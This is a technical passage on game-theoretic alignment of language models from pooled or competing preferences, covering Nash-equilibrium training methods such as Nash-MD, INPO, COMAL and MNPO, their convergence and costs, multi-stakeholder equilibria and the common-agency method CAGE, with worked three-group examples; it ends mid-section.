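The response that rises most, $y_2$, has the smallest share at the equilibrium. It gains at first because it beats $y_3$ by a wide margin and $y_3$ is still common. As $y_3$ becomes rarer, $y_2$ loses this advantage, and $y_1$ gains because it beats $y_2$. Once $y_1$ is common, $y_3$ gains, which then allows $y_2$ to gain again.

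### Convergence of the average and of the last policy

With very small steps, the probabilities in the example follow a closed loop around the equilibrium, so the share of $y_2$ keeps swinging between about 8% and 37%. What each group gets therefore depends on when the developer stops. On the example's scale, G2 gets about 0.49 when the share of $y_2$ is highest and 0.25 when it is lowest.

Larger steps make things worse. When every response has a positive probability at the equilibrium $\pi^*$, as here, one update changes the distance from it by

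$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,(P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)}$$

The right side is never negative, because the exponents average zero under $\pi_t$ and the exponential function curves upwards. It is zero only if every response wins exactly half its comparisons. The first step in the table raises the distance from 0.0690 to 0.0696, and later steps increase it further, so the policy spirals outwards.

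The average of all the policies still approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. Each response's probability returns to its starting value after a full circuit of the closed loop, so all three responses have the same average win rate over that circuit. All three therefore have the same win rate against the average policy, which is true only of the equilibrium. Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

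Using the average policy takes a lot of resources for a language model, because a developer would have to keep every saved model and pick one at random for each response. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, knew of nobody who had done this. Averaging the models' parameters takes fewer resources, but it only approximates the average policy because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters.

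### How the KL penalty steadies training and moves the answer

The penalised game has only one equilibrium, and the KL penalty also makes the last policy converge to it by adding a pull to every update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\;e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the right side must still be rescaled to add up to 1. Each step now shrinks part of the difference between the current policy and the reference policy, which counteracts the outward spiral. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and exact win rates, each step multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most $1 - \eta\tau/2$. With the largest step size their theorem allows, halving the distance takes up to about 70 steps at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 6,900 at $\tau = 0.01$. A weaker penalty brings the penalised equilibrium closer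 to the original one, but training can take much longer to converge.

The place where the updates stop satisfies a fixed-point equation, which Horwitz and colleagues write in terms of log-probabilities:

$$\pi_\tau^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi_\tau^*)/\tau}$$

In the original equilibrium, every response that the policy uses wins exactly half its comparisons with that policy. Here, responses can have different win rates, and the better ones are more likely. In the example, with a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium win rate of $y_1$ is 0.031 higher than that of $y_2$. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore $e^{0.031/0.1}$, or about 1.36, which corresponds to roughly 44% and 32%. A rival that always gives $y_1$ wins 52.5% of the time against this policy, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to win at least half its comparisons.

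The equation also limits how far training can move the policy from the reference policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio between two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. If the reference policy almost never gives a minority's favourite response, a strong penalty can keep that response rare whichever responses people prefer in the comparisons.

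A weak penalty can also increase the amount of data needed. People compare responses produced by the current policy, so they may never judge a response that it rarely gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data needs of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$, and it proposes deliberate exploration as a remedy.

### Nash-MD and the INPO loss

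Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that its last policy converges. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})}$$

This update differs from mirror descent with a penalty only in the last exponent, which scores responses against the blend instead of against $\pi_t$. With a step size that shrinks over time, the distance to the penalised equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this worst-case bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates.

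Nash-MD doesn't need to store old policies, but it does need samples from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Computing this blend exactly would require summing over all possible texts to get its normalising constant, so the practical version approximates it. Munos and colleagues tested different mixing weights on a text summarisation task. Training against a blend with 12.5% to 37.5% of the weight on the reference policy worked better than training against either policy alone.

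Zhang and colleagues' method, INPO, samples only from the current policy and avoids the normalising constant by working with ratios. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the constant cancels, and the penalised update becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} + \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} + \eta\,\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big]$$

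The last term still contains two average win rates, which would take many comparisons to estimate. INPO replaces it with a constant. Let $h(y,y')$ be the log-ratio of the policy in training minus the first two terms on the right. Draw two responses from $\pi_t$, let a single comparison choose a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_w, y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

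The three-group example shows why this works. Suppose the starting probabilities are equal, $\eta = 1$ and there is no penalty. When $y_1$ meets $y_2$, the target log-ratio is 0.5 in 65% of comparisons and −0.5 in the other 35%, which averages 0.15. The average targets are 0.25 for $y_2$ over $y_3$ and 0.10 for $y_3$ over $y_1$. No policy can match all three averages, because log-ratios around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 0.5. The least-squares fit changes the log-probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ by 0.017, 0.033 and −0.050, apart from a shared constant. These changes equal the three win rates minus a half, so minimizing the loss reproduces the multiplicative update without calculating win rates.

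The equivalence requires both responses to be random draws from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead draw eight responses per prompt, run a small tournament, and train on the best and the worst, so the theory no longer describes the training exactly. The tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapt the same update to image generators. They use a logistic loss that pushes each pair in the right direction instead of matching an exact target. They report better results than earlier preference-based methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

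### Later methods and their costs

Nash-MD and INPO both converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Liu and colleagues designed COMAL to reach the original game's equilibrium, which is guaranteed to win at least half of comparisons. COMAL solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. In the three-group example with $\tau = 0.1$, the distance from the original equilibrium falls from 0.069 to 0.038, 0.021, 0.012 and 0.007 in four rounds. The fourth policy gives the responses about 56%, 17% and 27% of the time. However, each round requires solving a whole game, and the original reference policy has less and less influence on the result, which a developer who chose that policy for safety reasons may not want.

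Another approach is to look ahead. An extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the win rates there, and uses them to update from the original position. In the example, the trial step would show that $y_2$ does less well once it is more common. This correction stops the spiral but requires a second calculation per update. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies the extragradient method to language models. Optimistic methods avoid the extra calculation by using the previous step to predict the next one. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy of one such method converges to the original equilibrium at a geometric rate after an initial phase.

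That proof and the one for COMAL both assume that the game has an equilibrium in which every available response has a positive probability. The three-group example meets this assumption. A real language model probably doesn't, because every text it could produce would have to win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium. If the model has even a tiny chance of producing gibberish that nearly everyone dislikes, the assumption fails. It also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The methods may still work in these cases, but the theorems don't show it.

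*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also aims for last-iterate convergence. It builds on magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the current policy toward a chosen policy called the magnet. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) groups it with methods that improve the guarantees for the penalised game.

Tiapkin and colleagues study policies represented by a neural network. Most earlier proofs adjust each response's probability directly, but changing a network's parameters for one response also affects others. Their proof that simple self-play converges requires a penalty above a certain strength, and progress was uneven in small experiments with weak penalties. Their remedy, Nash Prox, uses a fixed reference policy to limit how far the model can drift overall and a slowly updated copy of the model to keep each step small. The idealised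 version converges without the minimum penalty. The practical version updates the copy by a moving average, which is easier to run but only approximates the version the theorem covers.

| Method | Target | What converges | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, no penalty | Original equilibrium | Average policy | Storing and running many models |
| Nash-MD | Penalised equilibrium | Last policy | Sampling from a blend of two models |
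| INPO | Penalised equilibrium | Last policy | New comparisons in every round |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | Last policy | A whole game per round; every response must have positive probability |
| Extragradient | Penalised equilibrium | Last policy | Two calculations per update |
| Nash Prox | Penalised equilibrium | Last policy | An extra copy of the model |

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

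A developer who has trained a model needs to know how close it is to an equilibrium policy. The usual measure is the duality gap. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the first player's payoff, including any penalties,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi,\pi_2)$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium policy and positive for any other policy. Without a penalty, it is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds 0.5. In the three-group example, always giving $y_2$ has a gap of 0.30, because $y_1$ beats it 65% of the time. The gap is 0.067 for a policy that gives every response equal probability and 0.049 for the penalised equilibrium at $\tau = 0.1$.

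For mirror descent with a penalty, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds. Measuring the gap with three responses requires checking only three fixed rivals. For a language model, it requires training another model to beat the first, and if that search fails, a stronger rival may still exist. Errors in the preference model also carry over into the result.

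In language-model experiments, researchers usually report a policy's win rates against a few other trained models. A policy that loses to any of them is not an equilibrium of the unpenalised game, but a policy that beats them all may not be one either.

### Results on language models

Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B. The smaller Gemma-2-2B judged responses during training, and the larger Gemma-3-27B judged the final comparisons on new prompts. The two baselines were online versions of IPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on comparisons but assumes a Bradley–Terry reward.

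| Comparison | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Nash Prox against the starting model | 94.3% |
| Nash Prox against online IPO | 56.3% |
| Nash Prox against online DPO | 53.4% |
| Online DPO against online IPO | 52.8% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for the last three rows are about ±1.7 points, so the differences are probably not sampling noise. But online IPO, a self-play method for the penalised game, did worse than online DPO, which isn't designed to solve that game. Most of the improvement over the starting model seems to come from training on fresh comparisons, and less from the choice of algorithm.

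Nash-MD and EGPO are missing from the table because they were too slow. Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD spent most of its time sampling from the blended policy, and the available EGPO code repeatedly moved data in and out of the processors' memory. EGPO's slowness may therefore be due more to that code than to extragradient methods.

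Liu and colleagues' earlier test of COMAL on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model ran for up to 42 rounds, each taking about five hours on eight GPUs. COMAL's best version beat INPO's best 51.3% of the time. On a test set of about 800 prompts, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One model judged the outputs in both training and testing, so the result shows how well each method satisfied that judge.

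These experiments test whether a method can find responses that one automated judge prefers. None of them includes groups of people with known, conflicting preferences, and the judge may not have preference cycles like the one in the three-group example. Liu and colleagues show cycling directly, but in an artificial game with three responses. In that game, iterative versions of DPO and IPO kept cycling, INPO settled on a policy other than the original equilibrium, and COMAL reached that equilibrium.

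### What is lost with several players

All these methods rely on the pooled game being symmetric and zero-sum, but some changes to the payoff preserve enough of this structure. Horwitz and colleagues make each player's payoff depend on bad outcomes as well as the average win rate, so the two payoffs are no longer exact opposites. For a broad class of such risk measures, they prove that the equilibrium is still symmetric, and self-play with one model can still find it.

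When stakeholders become separate players with their own payoffs, this structure usually disappears. Nash's theorem still guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find one. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, because a path from a known starting point must end at one. The path can be exponentially long, and no known shortcut always works. The class also includes finding the fixed points that Nash's proof relies on. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that finding an equilibrium is this hard even with two players when the game isn't zero-sum.

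These are worst-case results, so a particular alignment game may still be easy to solve. The common-agency game is easy because its equilibrium also maximises a single score. But a developer can't assume this in general, and adding a player for each stakeholder may remove the guarantee that training will find an equilibrium.

A small duality gap is also less informative when a game has several equilibria. In general-sum games, the corresponding measure is the most any player could gain by changing only its own choice. This is zero at every equilibrium, including those that serve one group badly.

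Self-play also has a weaker guarantee in general-sum games than in two-player zero-sum games. Mirror descent is a no-regret method, which means that in the long run a player using it does about as well as it would have done with any single fixed choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the distribution of their joint choices over time approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

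A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' choices. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player its own part, no player could expect to gain by disobeying. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to obey before they hear their part, which is a weaker test. Learning rules with a stricter no-regret property reach ordinary correlated equilibria, and for a small payoff table a linear program can find one directly.

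Nash's matching game, in which both players gain 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't, shows the difference. If a mediator tosses one coin and tells both players to choose a or both to choose b, neither has a reason to disobey, and each gets 1. Each player chooses a in half of the tosses. But if each player tosses its own coin instead, they again lose 4.5 on average. A developer who trained one policy per stakeholder and saved only each policy's average could lose the coordination in the same way. To keep it, the developer would have to act as the mediator and supply the shared signal.

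## What happens when each stakeholder trains its own policy?

A developer could give each stakeholder its own policy and let the policies compete. The closest existing attempt is Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO), by Wu and colleagues. One version of MNPO uses the same judge for all the policies, so adding players doesn't add stakeholders. Another version gives each policy its own reward model.

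### Many players and one judge

In the shared-judge game, $n$ policies answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the rate at which the judge prefers its response to the others', minus a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues describe this rate as an average over the opponents, but in their formula the judge compares one response with the whole group at once. If the policies are identical at equilibrium, the average pairwise win rate is $1/2$, while the chance of being picked from the whole group is $1/n$. They report $1/n$, although their training rule uses pairwise averages.

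With pairwise averages, the two-player equilibrium policy remains a solution for any number of players. In the three-group example, G2 therefore gets 0.35 whether the game has two players or twenty.

In practice only one policy is in training. Its opponents are earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. For a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$, the loss in round $t$ is

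$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{D}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2}\lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} \;\Big\|\; \eta\,\delta^*\Big]$$

The weights $\lambda_j$ set how much each checkpoint counts, $\delta^*$ is a target gap in reward, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between the two sides, for example as their squared difference. The new policy should favour the winner over the loser by about $\eta\,\delta^*$ more than the checkpoints did. Using several checkpoints may make training more stable, because the policy can't adapt only to the quirks of the latest one.

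A frozen checkpoint makes no choice and receives no payoff, so it isn't a player in the game-theoretic sense. In Wu and colleagues' classification, however, the number of players is essentially the number of models in the loss. INPO is a three-player method because its loss contains the current policy and the reference policy as well as the policy being trained, and DPO is a two-player method because its loss contains only the reference policy and the policy being trained.

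### A reward model for each policy

The second version replaces the shared judge with a separate one for each player. Player $i$'s payoff becomes

$$J_i = P_i(\pi_i \succ \{\pi_j\}_{j\neq i}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $P_i$ is the win rate according to player $i$'s own reward model. Each policy generates pairs of responses, its own reward model picks the winners, and the loss takes the same form as before, with the other players' policies in place of the checkpoints:

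$$\mathcal{L}_i(\pi) = \mathbb{D}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_j(y_w)}{\pi_j(y_l)} \;\Big\|\; \eta\,\delta_i^*\Big]$$

This version can represent stakeholders separately if each has a reward model, but it loses the convergence guarantee. With one judge, whenever one policy wins a comparison, another loses it, so the average win rates always have the same sum. With separate judges, both policies can win. If G1's policy gives $y_1$ and G2's gives $y_2$, each group prefers its own policy's response. The game is then general-sum, and Wu and colleagues state that their formal guarantees no longer apply. They suggest coarse correlated equilibrium as a possible replacement.

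In the three-group example, the equilibrium itself is easy to find. Suppose each group judges by its own ranking and there is no KL penalty. These are G1's win rates by its own standard, with ties counting as a half:

| G1's policy always gives | Opponent gives $y_1$ | Opponent gives $y_2$ | Opponent gives $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

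Each entry in the first row is at least as high as the one below it, so G1 does at least as well by giving its favourite response, whatever the others do. Averaging over several opponents doesn't change this. The other two groups have the same table with the responses relabelled, so the same is true for them. The policies are therefore in equilibrium when G1's always gives $y_1$, G2's always gives $y_2$, and G3's always gives $y_3$.

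There is no other equilibrium. G1 could give $y_2$ in equilibrium only if G2 and G3 always gave $y_3$. But G2 would always give $y_3$, its second choice, only if G1 and G3 always gave $y_1$, and G3 can't always give both $y_1$ and $y_3$. The same argument works for the other groups.

The game produces three policies, one per group, and every player gets the maximum payoff of 1. The calculation doesn't use the group sizes of 40%, 35% and 25%. Each group ends up with the policy it would have reached by training alone on its own preferences, so the game doesn't resolve the disagreements between groups.

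### What the training rule does instead

The training rule may not reach this equilibrium. In Wu and colleagues' ideal update, a policy's next version starts from the geometric mean of the *other* players' policies, then raises the probability of the responses that win most often. When all players share a judge and a starting point, their policies are identical, so using the others' policies makes no difference. With separate judges, the averaging pulls each group's policy towards those of groups that disagree with it.

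Suppose the three groups all start from equal probabilities and use this update with their own rankings and a step size of $\eta = 1$. After one step, G1's policy gives its favourite, $y_1$, 45% of the time. It then settles at about 41% for $y_1$, 33% for $y_2$ and 26% for $y_3$, although at the game's equilibrium it would give $y_1$ every time. Each step halves and reverses the gap between any two policies before the groups' own preferences push them apart again. A smaller step size leaves the policies even closer together. The three policies end up as similar compromises, which may be useful, but none is a best reply under the stated payoff.

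### Somebody must still choose among the policies

Wu and colleagues' algorithm for separate reward models ends by returning all $n$ policies, and their results table accordingly lists three separate models. A developer who wants one system still has to choose one or combine them. If the groups in the example each train to equilibrium, the developer could use their policies in several ways:

| Use of the three policies | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
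|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user gets their own group's policy | Depends on the user | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everyone gets the largest group's policy | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A policy drawn by population share | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| A policy drawn with equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four rows are compatible with the same equilibrium. The first row looks best, but the developer must know which group each user belongs to, and it works only when a response affects just the person who reads it. A rule about what the model may say about third parties can't vary by user.

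Voting on the three outputs doesn't help either, because they are $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the same responses that formed the original majority cycle.

Even two methods that are both easy to justify as "averaging the models" can favour different groups. Suppose training stops early and each policy gives its group's favourite 90% of the time, the second choice 9% and the last choice 1%. Drawing a policy at random by population share makes $y_1$ the most likely response, at 39% against 35% for $y_2$. Averaging the log-probabilities with the same weights, which amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean, makes $y_2$ the most likely, at 40% against 36% for $y_1$. The geometric mean greatly lowers the probability of a response that any sizeable group's policy almost never gives, and G2's policy almost never gives $y_1$.

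### Three reward models in place of people

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model with 9 billion parameters, over three rounds of training, each with new prompts. Reward models stood in for people. The shared-judge version used ArmoRM, and the other had three players, which used ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM-8B respectively. For the final evaluation, GPT-5-mini judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

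| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 |
| MNPO, shared preferences | 57.27 | 52.26 |
| MNPO, separate preferences (three models) | 56.01 to 59.64 | 50.34 to 51.17 |

On Arena-Hard, all three separately trained models beat INPO but score slightly below the shared-judge model. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with Athene scores highest of all, and the one trained with Skywork scores just below INPO.

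Some of the improvement over INPO may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues searched over checkpoint weights and step sizes for their own method but ran INPO with its published settings. The size of the lead also depends on the judge. In repeated runs, the shared-judge model led INPO by 4.8 points with an older GPT-4 model as judge, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. Adding checkpoints raised the AlpacaEval score from 54.3 with two players to 57.3 with three, but only to 57.4 with four.

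A single judge's scores can show whether training produced answers that this judge likes, but not whether three models serve three groups. In the example, a judge with G1's ranking would give G1's policy 1, G2's policy 0.5 and G3's policy 0, even though each policy suits its own group perfectly. We would expect high and similar scores from one judge if the three reward models mostly rank answers the same way, or if the training rule pulls the policies together. GPT-5 itself scores 41.42 on Arena-Hard in this setup, about 11 points below the 9-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues present this as a surprising success for their method, but it may equally reflect what the judge rewards.

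In their abstract, Wu and colleagues claim better alignment "under heterogeneous annotator conditions". They could test this by scoring each of the three models with each of the three reward models, to see whether each model scores highest on its own reward model. In their appendices, they vary the number of players, the base model and the judge, but include no test by group. The closest they come is a comparison of two separate players with three, where adding the third raised every model's AlpacaEval score by 1.8 to 3.9 points. GPT-5-mini did all the scoring there too, so the gain suggests that training with a mixture of reward models improves answers in general, but it is weak evidence of whose preferences the models follow.

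### Competing models that choose whom to serve

Separate policies can also arise without a developer assigning them to groups. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which language models run social media accounts and compete for attention. The players are the $M$ accounts, not the groups, which matter only as audiences that an account may or may not gain by serving.

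Each account chooses how much weight to give each of $D$ groups. For every group $d$ there is a model $\nu_d$ that imitates its members' answers, and account $m$'s policy is the mixture

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{m,d}\,\nu_d(y \mid x)$$

with weights that add up to 1. A strategy is therefore a short list of weights instead of a probability for every possible text, which makes the equilibrium much easier to compute. Account $m$'s payoff has three parts:

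$$u_m = \beta_A\, a^\top w_m \;-\; \beta_I\, w_m^\top C\, w_m \;-\; \beta_D \sum_{j\neq m} w_m^\top w_j$$

The first part rewards attention, where $a_d$ is the population share of group $d$. The second is meant to penalise inconsistency, using a matrix $C$ that measures how much the groups' models disagree. The third penalises similarity to the other accounts, because accounts with similar content split the same audience. The three coefficients are the same for every account, and Wang and colleagues treat them as something the platform controls through ranking and recommendation.

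Suppose every group gets some weight at the equilibrium. An account then can't gain by moving a little weight from one group to another, so the marginal payoff of every group must equal the same number, $\lambda^*$. Comparing these conditions across accounts shows that, apart from a few exceptional coefficient values, all the accounts choose the same mix:

$$w^* = \big(2\beta_I C + (M-1)\beta_D I\big)^{-1}\big(\beta_A a - \lambda^* \mathbf{1}\big)$$

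Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and $\lambda^*$ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. If the formula gives a weight of zero or less, no equilibrium of this kind exists, and at least one account must leave out at least one group.

In the three-group example, let each group's model always give that group's favourite. Any two groups then disagree equally, by an average of $d = 2/3$ across the three responses, and the formula reduces to

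$$w_g = \frac13 + \frac{\beta_A\,(a_g - \frac13)}{2\beta_I d + (M-1)\beta_D}$$

Every group starts from a third. Attention moves weight towards the large groups, and the other two incentives hold it back. With three accounts and $\beta_I = 0.15$:

| Attention $\beta_A$ | Diversity $\beta_D$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 3.5 | 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% |

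Wang and colleagues call a group politically excluded when its weight falls below 5%, as G3's does in the second row. They propose correcting this with a stronger diversity incentive, which brings G3 back to 20% in the third row. Doubling the number of accounts from three to six would have the same effect, because only the product $(M-1)\beta_D$ matters. The number of players therefore changes what groups receive here, although the players are accounts rather than groups.

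### A second equilibrium with specialised accounts

The formula covers only equilibria in which every account serves every group. The coefficients in the first row of the table also allow an equilibrium in which each account copies a single group and no two copy the same group. An account that moved weight to a second group would earn less, because it would compete with the account already serving that group. All three accounts have higher payoffs in this equilibrium (0.20, 0.15 and 0.05) than when each serves every group (about −0.07 each).

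Wang and colleagues leave such cases out of their experiments because some weight is zero, which they think makes exclusion inevitable. But they define exclusion as being ignored by *every* model, and here each group has an account that serves it completely. Whether this benefits the groups depends on how users find accounts. Users who can pick their own will see their favourite response, while users the platform assigns at random will see it a third of the time. The platform therefore still decides how to combine the policies.

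### Which groups drop out in the experiments

To see how often exclusion occurs, Wang and colleagues computed the equilibrium over a wide range of coefficients, using group models for six political subgroups, five world regions and five personality traits. They trained the personality models themselves and reused existing models for the political and regional groups. In these experiments, the formula determined whom to serve, and the language models supplied only its inputs.

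The theory takes population shares as inputs, but the experiments instead use a measure of how closely each group model's answers to survey questions match the distribution of people's actual answers. A group can therefore count as "attractive" because its model's answers resemble the public's, even if the group has few members.

Excluded groups tend to be the unusual ones, a pattern Wang and colleagues call a tyranny of the middle. Among the group models built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five traits, the neuroticism model had the highest attractiveness, but its weight fell towards zero as the inconsistency penalty rose because its answers differed most from the rest.

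Part of the pattern follows directly from the paper's definition of inconsistency. The penalty adds up the disagreement between each pair of groups, multiplied by $(w_i + w_j)^2$. An account that copies one group faithfully is consistent, but it is still penalized for all of that group's disagreements with the others. In the three-group example, the penalty is $2d$ for copying a single group and only $\tfrac43 d$ for mixing all three equally. The penalty therefore favors mixing conflicting groups over representing one of them, and it falls most heavily on the group that differs most. The squared terms $w_i^2$ and $w_j^2$ keep the payoff concave, which the closed-form solution needs, but a penalty on actual mixing, such as disagreement multiplied by $w_i w_j$, would be zero for a faithful copy.

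Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models make exclusion worse. Among settings where the all-groups equilibrium exists, the personality-trait models fell below the 5% threshold at these rates:

| Base model | Type | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 1.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reasoning | 5.04% |
| Qwen3-7B | Ordinary | 0.23% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 4.07% |

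For the smaller pair, the comparison depends on how missing equilibria are counted. The published figures imply that the all-groups equilibrium fails to exist in about 55% of settings for the ordinary Qwen3-4B, against about 10% for the reasoning version. If a missing equilibrium counts as exclusion, as Wang and colleagues' reasoning suggests, the ordinary model could be the worse of the two. The three larger models don't have this problem, since the equilibrium is missing in 7% to 9% of settings for each. The cleaner evidence therefore comes from only one reasoning model and one dataset.

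The correction worked in the illustrated case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where raising the diversity coefficient from 0 to 1 removed most of the region in which the conscientiousness group was excluded. To use it in practice, a company would need to know how its platform's ranking rules translate into the three coefficients, which the experiments don't estimate for any real platform. The company would also have to want the change, and one that earns money from attention may prefer a high $\beta_A$.

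## What happens when stakeholders compete to steer one policy?

Training a separate policy for each stakeholder leaves the developer to decide which policy people see. In a common-agency game, the stakeholders instead compete to influence a single policy. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) developed the general theory for cases in which several principals independently offer incentives to one agent. In one of its examples, several levels of government tax the same firm, each trying to raise revenue and change how much the firm pollutes.

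### Several principals and one agent

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal announces a payment for every possible outcome. A payment can be negative, like a tax or a fine. The agent considers only the total payment for each outcome when deciding what to do or whether to take part. The principals are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by changing its own payments, given how the agent would respond.

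Any principal can change the total offer to whatever it prefers by cancelling the others' offers and adding its own. In equilibrium, no principal wants to do this, so the total must be the cheapest one that gets the agent to behave as it does. Otherwise, a principal could get the same behaviour for less and keep the saving. The behaviour can still be worse for the principals than what they would have chosen together.

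### One token in CAGE

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to a language model in a method called Common-Agency Games for Alignment (CAGE). CAGE steers the model as it generates text, without retraining it, by playing a new game for every token. The model is the agent, and the principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Suppose the model is choosing its next token $y$ from a short list of candidates. The reward model for objective $j$ gives each candidate a reward $q_j(y)$, and $w_j$ is the weight the user gives that objective. The game has three parts.

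1. Each principal offers an incentive $b_j(y)$ for each candidate. The offer can't be negative and can't exceed the weighted reward, so $0 \le b_j(y) \le w_j q_j(y)$.
2. The model adds up the offers, $B(y) = \sum_j b_j(y)$, and treats the total as its reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, its best policy has the same form as in standard reward training:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{B(y)/\tau}$$

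3. Each principal receives its weighted reward for the chosen token and pays what it offered for that token. On average, this gives it

$$u_j = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[w_j q_j(y) - b_j(y)\big]$$

The payment is only a number in the calculation, and nobody receives it. Its purpose is to give each principal a reason not to offer its full reward for everything it likes.

A principal's best reply follows from weighing these two effects. Raising the offer for $y$ slightly makes $y$ more likely, which helps to the extent that the principal's net value for $y$ exceeds its average payoff $u_j$. It also raises the payment whenever the model picks $y$. The two effects balance when the principal keeps exactly $u_j + \tau$ on every token it pays for, so its best offer is

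$$b_j(y) = \max\{0,\; w_j q_j(y) - u_j - \tau\}$$

A principal therefore always holds back at least $\tau$, and the upper limit on offers never takes effect. The lower limit matters much more because a principal can't penalize the model for a token it dislikes and can only offer rewards for the alternatives.

The lower limit also causes a problem when rewards are negative. This can happen in the experiments because a token's reward is the log of the ratio of its probability under the reward model to its probability under the base model. No offer satisfies the limits for tokens with negative rewards unless the developer adjusts the rewards first. Setting negative rewards to zero would erase the difference between a token with a slightly negative harmlessness reward and one with a strongly negative harmlessness reward.

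### Two opposed principals

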